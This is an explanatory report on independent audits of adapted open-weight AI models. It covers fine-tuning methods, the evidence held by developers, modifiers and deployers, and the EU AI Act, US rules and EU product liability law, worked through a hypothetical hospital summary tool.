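# Independent audits of adapted open-weight AI models, and who answers for them

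## What an adapted open-weight model is, and who holds which evidence

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Software firms, hospitals and public bodies adapt these models to specific tasks and use them. To audit an adapted model is to assess it against a stated standard, using evidence that a third party can check, and to report a conclusion. This is harder than auditing a product with one maker, because at least two organisations have shaped the model's behaviour and none has seen everything the others did.

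In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and publishes it. A clinical software firm downloads the model, trains it further on 50 million tokens of clinical notes and sells it to a hospital. The developer has used 300,000 times as many tokens as the firm. The hospital runs the model on its own computers to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened during a stay. The scale is realistic, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own open-weight family, describes an 8-billion-parameter model and a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

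Suppose one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a patient is harmed. This case raises the three questions that most of the argument about auditing adapted models concerns: who must answer for the harm, what evidence can show about where the fault arose, and whose evidence to believe when the developer, firm and hospital each have an interest in the result.

### From training to release

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in that computation. Pre-training adjusts them in small steps to make the actual next token of the training text more probable. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Developers train it to do both in a later stage called post-training, and the part of that stage aimed at preventing harmful output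 is safety training. Meta published its 8-billion-parameter model both before and after post-training, and a firm could start from either version. The version it starts from is the base model.

Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so it can't be locked separately. Anyone who can change the weights can also change the effects of safety training, on purpose or by accident. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who run the model themselves can switch them off.

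*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" only for models with downloadable parameters and notes that most such releases omit the training pipeline and the datasets. People often call these models "open source", which overstates what developers release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, those with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

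The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that nobody can recall every copy of a published model, and that its developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version. If the developer in the example later finds a flaw, the hospital will keep running the flawed weights until someone at the hospital or the firm replaces them.

### Ways to change a model

Full fine-tuning continues training the published model on new text and can change every weight. It produces a complete new set of 8 billion weights.

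Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept the published weights frozen and trained only a small correction. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Call one of them W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step of training the adapted model is identical to the base model. The saving is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or one 256th as many. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4 and cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

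How the firm delivers the correction matters to an auditor. The firm can ship B and A as a small file alongside the unchanged base model, or it can add the correction to W₀ and ship the result, W. In the second case, the hospital receives an ordinary set of weights in which the correction is not visible. Because W₀ is public, anyone who holds W can subtract W₀ from it to isolate the change, provided that the firm named the right base model and has not compressed W since. The difference shows which weights changed, but not how the change affects a discharge summary.

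Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by a weighted average. The parent models may have different developers and different histories of safety testing. Hugging Face lets an uploader list more than one base model and labels the relation as fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge, according to its *Hub documentation*. Uploaders supply this record of descent themselves, and *modelDNA* (2026), which counts 2.9 million model repositories on the platform, describes it as "almost entirely on the honor system".

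Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning removes some weights. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and because the two models' weights don't correspond, one set can't be subtracted from the other. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that such techniques can reduce performance and that their suitability depends on the task. A quantized copy of a tested model therefore needs some separate testing.

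Other changes leave the weights alone. The hospital may write standing instructions that precede every request (a system prompt), attach a search tool that fetches passages from the patient's record (retrieval), or add a filter. Any of these could cause the allergy to be left out. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) uses the example of a law firm's AI research assistant and counts the retrieval index, the prompts, the drafting template, the citation checker and the lawyers' review procedure as parts of the object under test, alongside the model. In the paper's hypothetical figures, one frozen application produces faulty drafts on 38 of 200 requests of one type and 52 of 200 of another. After review by lawyers, 1 faulty memo remains in the first group and 18 in the second. A test of the model alone would have missed most of that difference.

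### The parties and their records

The organisation that trained and released the base model is the developer. The software firm is the modifier and the hospital is the deployer, though a hospital that did its own fine-tuning would be both. If the hospital instead rented access over the internet, there would also be a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers. The host would hold the weights and perhaps the logs. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* describes a similar chain and places evaluators and independent auditors at several points along it. One of its real examples of a modifier is Meditron, a medical fine-tune of Meta's Llama. The guidance calls the developer a "model provider", but "provider" is a defined term in EU law and does not always mean the developer.

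Real chains are often longer than the example. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a repackager, had the largest share of downloads of any account, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had 9.6%. The software firm might easily have started from a repackager's copy. Casper and colleagues add that when a model is modified in many stages, often across jurisdictions, each actor could introduce harmful behaviour, and accountability is harder to settle.

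The table sets out who would ordinarily hold what in the hospital's case.

| Evidence | Developer | Software firm | Hospital | Outsider with the public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Yes | No | No | Only if published |
| Safety test results | Full results for the base model | Its own tests of the adapted model, if any | Its own trial, if any | Whatever the developer published |
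| Fine-tuning data | No | Yes | Only notes it supplied | No |
| Training logs | For the base model | For the fine-tuning | No | Rarely |
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes, as delivered | No, only the base model |
| Prompts and filters | Only those it released | Those it shipped | Those in use | Only those the developer released |
| Usage logs | No | Only if the contract provides for them | Yes | No |
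| Patient outcomes | No | No | In part, since patients also go elsewhere | No |

No column is complete, so tracing the missing allergy could take evidence from the hospital, the firm and the developer. An investigator would first check the hospital's logs to see whether the allergy was in the text that reached the model. If it wasn't, the retrieval tool is the likely cause. If it was, the investigator would run the same input through the firm's final weights and the public base model. If only the adapted model drops the allergy, the likely cause is the fine-tuning or later compression, and the firm's data would show whether its sample summaries tended to leave allergies out. If both models drop it, the investigator would need the developer's data, which neither the firm nor the hospital has seen.

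*When benchmark inferences do not compose* reaches the same conclusion in general terms. A developer can document the exact build, the test items and the known failures. Only a deployer can sample its own requests, watch its own staff review the output and record what happened afterwards. The paper names hospitals among those with such records. Independent evaluators can run tests with both the developer and the deployer, but they cannot infer a concealed lineage or a local workflow from a product label. If a claim concerns something that none of these parties can observe, the paper treats the missing evidence as a defect in the claim. That seems right, because "safe for clinical use" is a claim about patients, and a developer that has no patients cannot support it alone.

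Some of these records may never exist, because a firm that does not log its fine-tuning runs cannot give an auditor those logs, even if it is willing to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents software that records fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring events in a single log that shows whether it was later tampered with. The software is a proof of concept, and the paper leaves to future research how developers and auditors would use it in practice.

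### Evaluation, self-assessment, audit and certification

An evaluation measures how a model performs. For example, someone might give the hospital's model 500 test records that contain allergies and find that 12 of the summaries omit them. An audit also has to address whether 12 is too many, whether the test records resemble those of the hospital's patients, and whether the model tested was the one the firm delivered.

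The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC (2020), the two international bodies that jointly publish technical standards. They define an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An organisation can audit itself under this definition, so ISO/IEC classify assessments by who carries them out. The software firm's check of its own product is a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, even if the firm hires a consultant who works under its control. A trial by the hospital is a second-party assessment, because the hospital is a user. A third-party assessor is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in using the product.

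Certification is a formal statement by a third party about a product, process, system or person, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies. Buyers should look at what a certificate covers. The ISO/IEC standard for auditors of AI management systems (2025) concerns certificates for organisations that provide, develop or use AI. Such a certificate shows that a firm's management procedures meet a standard, but not that the model in the hospital reports allergies.

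### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, which are grouped here as access to outputs, to weights, and to data and records.

An auditor with "black-box" access sends inputs to the system and reads its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Casper and colleagues object that it hides the system's components, so an auditor who sees a harmless answer cannot tell whether the model produced it or a filter blocked something worse. Both points hold, because output tests can establish that summaries omit allergies but are much weaker at establishing why.

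Access to weights ("white-box") lets the auditor calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, examine the model's internal workings, and fine-tune a copy to bring out dormant abilities. Access to data and records ("outside-the-box") covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. With these, an auditor could discover that the 500 test records were already in the fine-tuning data, which would make a good score nearly worthless. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) stresses that how much an auditor sees is separate from whether someone could have altered the evidence first. Its scheme also treats independence as a matter of degree.

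Open release gives an auditor the second kind of access to the base model without anyone's permission, which is an advantage over closed models. The auditor can repeat the developer's published tests, attack the model for as long as they like and measure how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates such full-access work among the most important techniques available, since input-output tests cannot assess what happens once someone modifies the model.

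*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose proposal was written for closed-weight models, argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. An open base model eases this difficulty because the hospital's auditor can do some of the upstream work directly.

The weights give an auditor only some of the evidence. An auditor cannot tell from them which documents went into pre-training, or which unfavourable test results the developer withheld. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that an organisation wanting to rebuild a model with a different mixture of data needs materials and recipes that the developer may never have released. Without them, an auditor also cannot retrain the model without a suspect source to see whether the fault goes away.

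Only the base model is publicly available. The firm has not published its fine-tuned weights, and the hospital's prompts, logs and patient records are confidential. To test the model that writes the discharge summaries, an auditor has to ask the firm and the hospital for access.

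## What statutes and official guidance require of each party

An auditor can get the firm's fine-tuning data or the hospital's logs only if they kept them, and the law determines whether they had to. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act regulates models (the trained weights) separately from systems (the working products around them, such as the hospital's summary tool with its prompts, search function and filters). Most duties fall on the "provider", the party that develops a model or system (or has one developed) and places it on the market under its own name.

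The software firm therefore has to work out whether its fine-tuning made it the provider of a new model, which depends on how much computation the fine-tuning used, and whether it is the provider of a high-risk system, which depends on the system's purpose and risk. The firm can be a provider in one of these senses without being one in the other.

### The one-third test for models

The Act's model rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act does not specify what kind of change turns such a model into a new one, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the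 change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training computation as an indicative sign of such a change.

For a typical large language model, the guidelines estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, running the model forwards takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working backwards to find the corrections takes about four. In the running example:

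- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- the firm's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The firm is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000 and would need to train on 5 trillion tokens of clinical notes to reach it. Repeated passes over the same text count, since in one of the guidelines' worked examples the Commission counts 164 passes over 61 billion tokens as about 10 trillion tokens. But ten passes over the firm's notes would still leave it below the threshold by a factor of 10,000. If the firm used LoRA, its figure would be lower than the formula gives, because the computer skips the corrections for the frozen weights. The 30% error that the guidelines allow in such estimates would not change the result.

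If a modifier does not know how much computation went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For most models this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally regards a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose. For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in that category. If the developer in the example had disclosed nothing, the firm's threshold would fall to about a seventh of the value based on the original model's actual computation, and the firm's own computation would still be nearly 14,000 times below the reduced threshold.

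Several of the changes described earlier use little or no training computation. A new system prompt and simple quantization use none. Merging is harder to classify, because two models can be averaged in minutes but the result contains whatever went into both. The Commission counts the training of all the merged weights when it estimates a merged model's cumulative total, but the guidelines leave unclear whether the person who merged them has "used" that computation for a modification. The guidelines also give no rule for adding up changes by different companies, so five firms in a chain could each add 20% of the original computation without any of them exceeding the threshold.

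A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on limited duties. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to document the original model, and usually could not. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless an exemption applies. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

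### Whether the threshold is too high

The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Experiments described later in this report show that small fine-tunes can weaken safety training, and a firm that trained a model on a few thousand badly chosen examples could teach it to leave out allergies. If the rule is meant to catch changes that matter, a threshold 100,000 times the computation of an ordinary commercial fine-tune looks misplaced.

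The Commission's reasons are partly practical, since training computation is a single number that a company can estimate for itself. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, because training a larger model on the same amount of new text requires more computation. The Commission expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data, which makes new documentation and a new copyright summary useful. In its published answers to common questions, it adds that it wants the vast majority of companies to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. It accepts in the guidelines that few modifications may meet the criterion now, and describes the rule as forward-looking.

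The objection is weaker than it first appears for the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model. If the threshold were low enough to cover the firm, the firm would owe a description of its fine-tuning, a copyright policy and a data summary. These would help an auditor, but none would oblige the firm to test whether the model reports allergies. Any such obligation has to come from the rules on high-risk systems.

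The objection is stronger for systemic-risk models, because their providers must do real safety testing. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is doubtful for open weights, because anyone can make thousands of different small changes and the developer sees none of them.

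The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative and provide for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could argue that a modification that used little compute but had drastic effects had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The question-and-answer page is less flexible, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

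### When the system is high-risk

The rules for systems start from intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under EU product-safety law and needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Many medical devices meet that description.

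Whether the firm's tool is a medical device depends largely on what the firm intends it to do. If the firm sells it as a drafting aid that rearranges text a doctor has already written, it may not be a device. If the firm advertises that it flags dangerous prescriptions or proposes follow-up treatment, it probably is one, and software that informs treatment usually needs outside assessment. The firm makes this judgement itself, under the supervision of national authorities. Under the Commission's draft, a line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not count if the provider's examples or sales material promote them. The rest of this section assumes that the tool is a device that needs outside assessment.

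On that assumption, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, however little computation it used. It built its own system around a downloaded model, so it counts as a provider without having modified anyone else's system. The firm must manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve adequate accuracy and robustness. These duties apply much more directly to the missing allergy than the rules for models do.

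Article 25 deals with people further down the chain. A distributor, hospital or other third party takes over the duties of a provider in any of these cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

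So if the hospital relabelled the tool as its own and passed it to neighbouring clinics, it could become a provider without changing the model's weights, although the Commission notes that a contract may allocate the obligations differently. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that changes a general chat system's purpose by licensing it, writing a prompt template and using it to rank job applicants. The company has then become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. If its personnel staff use the same chat system only to summarise CVs, CERRE finds it unclear whether the company becomes a provider.

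### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Tests of unaffected parts need not be repeated, according to the Commission's general guide to product law, which CERRE uses to interpret the Act.

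This means the first assessment greatly affects later ones. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to scope their first assessment. A retrained version may not need reassessment if the firm's original file covers quarterly retraining on new notes from the same hospital, within stated performance limits, but it might if the file covers only the original weights.

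CERRE suggests that official guidance should consider changes at several levels: the model (fine-tuning, distillation), the surrounding system (new tools, data sources or prompts), the safeguards (filters and their settings) and the organisation (who reviews the output). A revised prompt could then trigger reassessment even though it uses no training computation. This approach seems better for a discharge summary, which depends on the prompts and the retrieval tool as well as the weights.

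It does not solve the problem of systems that use one another's outputs. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to score patients' surgical risk, and a second system on the ward uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The supplier of the scoring system retrains it on data from newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification.

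CERRE also recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime as a rule, with the option of a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. This would save software companies work, and CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which both gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. The periodic check is nonetheless sensible, and the one-third test for models has no equivalent. In its May draft, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the practical meaning of these terms was still unsettled.

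CERRE finds that a third party that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. If the third party becomes the provider, Article 25 requires the original system provider to cooperate and supply necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. How much information the original provider must supply in practice is undecided.

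### The hospital's duties and the outside assessor's role

Article 26 sets the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system. The hospital must follow the firm's instructions for use, assign trained and competent staff to oversee the tool, and monitor its performance. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. It must keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must tell the firm and the authorities and stop using the tool. The logging duty may be the most useful to an auditor, since any search for the missing allergy starts with the logs. If the tool is not high-risk, Article 26 does not apply and the hospital may have kept no logs.

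Only some high-risk systems need an outside assessment. Providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring, assess their own systems and declare that the systems comply. Providers of biometric systems need an outside body unless they have fully applied the relevant official standards. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product. As maker of a medical device in the class assumed here, the firm would need a "notified body", an assessor authorised by a member state. A firm that sold a similar fine-tune for sorting job applications would do its own assessment.

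A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Authorities can overrule that decision, but only if they notice the system. Much of the Act's high-risk regime therefore relies on what ISO/IEC call first-party assessment. The hospital's case is among the minority in which the law requires a third-party assessment.

The table applies both tests to variations on the example.

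| Change | Provider of a new model? | Duties for a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm fine-tunes on 50 million tokens and sells the result as a medical device | No, 100,000 times below the threshold | Yes, as provider |
| The hospital rewrites the prompt so that the tool also ranks emergency patients | No, no training computation | Probably yes, as provider, because the purpose has changed |
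| The hospital quantizes the model to run on cheaper computers | No | As deployer; as provider only if the change is substantial |
| A company trains the base model on 6 trillion more tokens and releases it for general use | Yes, indicatively | Not from the extra training alone |

### When the rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

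Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The hospital's tool is in the second group, so until August 2028 the firm must still comply with medical device law, but not with the AI Act's own high-risk requirements. The Act also exempts many systems already on the market when the rules start, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. This gives the firm a reason to sell early and to avoid later improvements that would count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could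 matter for a public hospital.

The delay is partly due to the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. This directly affects auditing, because their standards should make the high-risk requirements checkable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one standard had appeared by then, covering the management systems of companies that provide AI. The rest were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

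### What the developer must tell those who build on its model

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and to give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The Commission's question-and-answer page lists what this second set of documentation must cover: the model's intended tasks, its architecture and formats, the requirements for integrating it, and the type, origin and selection of the data. A company that does not receive this documentation can complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

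The developer of a free and open-source model does not have to write the technical documentation, prepare the package for downstream companies or appoint an EU representative. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that publishing them makes them more transparent.

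To meet the conditions, the licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including capabilities and limitations. The developer may not charge for access. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research use or requires companies above a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement. Meta's licence for Llama 3 has such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so a developer using the same terms would probably still owe the firm full documentation. The licence may restrict use for safety reasons if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly.

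The exemption makes an auditor's work harder because it waives, among other things, the requirement to provide a record of the developer's own tests. Public weights make up for some of the missing documents, but not for that record. The Commission acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so it kept the duty to publish a summary of that data.

Article 25(4) of the Act, as passed in 2024, requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article might therefore require a developer to make a written agreement with the firm even if the developer owes it no documents under Article 53. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that thousands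 of people download without contacting the developer.

### Independent evaluation of the most advanced models

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must document them in full, report serious incidents and evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators in time and found none. The second exception reflects a shortage of qualified evaluators. In its 2025 guidelines, the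 Commission said that it expected external evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and that the AI Office might set out a common approach.

None of these requirements apply to the 8-billion-parameter model. Its training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about one-fourteenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The EU thus asks for independent evaluation of the largest base models and of certain regulated products, but nobody outside the companies has to examine the wide range of small open models and fine-tunes that fall in neither group.

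### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets an absolute threshold, whereas the EU compares the modification with the original. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not appear to qualify. The base model in the example was trained with about 1/140 of the threshold, and the firm's modification adds a negligible amount.

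SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report, before each new release, how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to commission an independent audit, and it imposes no separate duties on a hospital that deploys a modified model.

Colorado took an approach closer to the EU's high-risk rules. Its 2024 AI statute, as first passed, treated a company as a developer if it deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, however small the change. Developers had to give deployers documentation, and deployers had to assess the system's impact. The legislature postponed these duties before their February 2026 start date, so a firm selling there needs to check the current text. In Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR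 and SAFE AI bills were still proposals in December 2026 and placed no duty on the developer, the firm or the hospital.

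## Liability, licences and the arguments over who should answer

The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, but it does not provide compensation for the patient with the penicillin allergy. Liability law covers that, and it also determines who bears the loss when nobody can show where a fault arose.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product however the customer obtains it, and the preamble names AI systems as an example. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damaged property. The hospital could not use the Directive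 to recover its own losses, and a job applicant could not use it to claim for discrimination by a fine-tuned recruitment model.

The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update. A tool sold in 2025 and substantially retrained in 2027 would therefore come under the new rules.

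The software firm is a manufacturer because it developed the tool and sells it. A hospital that fine-tuned a model for its own use could also be a manufacturer, but a hospital that only runs the firm's tool is not. It is liable for its own negligence under ordinary national law.

The developer's position is less clear. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would probably cover a university that published its code and weights for anyone to use. It might not cover a company that gives away weights, because the company may have withheld the code or restricted what users can do, and because supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity. The Directive does not mention model weights,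 so a court may also have to decide whether they are software or information, which is not a product. Software seems the better reading, since the weights largely determine the tool's output.

If the exclusion applies, a firm that builds on a non-commercial model answers for the developer's mistakes as well as its own, without the developer as a co-defendant.

### Component or modified product

The firm's work could fit two legal descriptions, with different results. Under the first, the tool is the firm's product and the base model is a component. The firm is then liable for any harm the component causes, and the patient can sue the developer too. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from the firm's instructions.

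On the other description, the firm has modified someone else's product. The Directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product-safety law has a test for "substantial", that test applies. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also add to or alter the hazard. This fallback test has no computing threshold, so a fine-tune far too small to meet the AI Act's one-third test could still count as substantial. The modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification".

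That defence is hard to apply to a language model, though it makes sense for a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old door. Full fine-tuning may leave no part of the model literally unaffected. A modifier that used LoRA could point to the frozen weights, but the correction LoRA adds changes what those weights produce. A court might do better to ask whether the unmodified base model makes the same mistake, which an auditor can test.

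The first description fits the firm better because it built a whole tool around the model. The second fits a company that fine-tunes a commercial model and republishes it.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes any modification it authorises or consents to. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading could make a commercial developer liable for every substantial fine-tune. The preamble supports a narrower reading, since it says that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it possible or failing to prohibit it. But an open licence actually grants permission. Courts will probably still reject the literal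 reading, because under it the rule on independent modifiers would almost never apply to openly licensed software.

### How the patient would prove the case

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the patient's case is plausible, they can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, including documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the preamble, a missing log counts as such a breach if the law requires the log.

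If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. According to the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this help. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but a firm that kept no record of its fine-tuning will have little evidence to use.

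Open weights may also weaken one of the firm's defences. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the firm knew. Anyone can test a public base model and publish the result, so a firm would struggle to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if an outside researcher had already reported it.

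The rules on evidence leave two gaps. First, the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only the firm must rely on national law to get the developer's test results or the hospital's logs. Second, a hospital that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could destroy the best evidence years before the patient sues. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but must usually do so within ten years of the product reaching the market.

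If the firm and the developer are both liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. The patient can therefore win without knowing which company caused the flaw. A doctor's failure to notice the omission does not reduce the firm's liability.

### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*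 (2026) noted that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

Late transposition matters because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but a patient in Vienna may for a time have a weaker case than one in Budapest. Some differences between national laws will last. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and that Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumptions.

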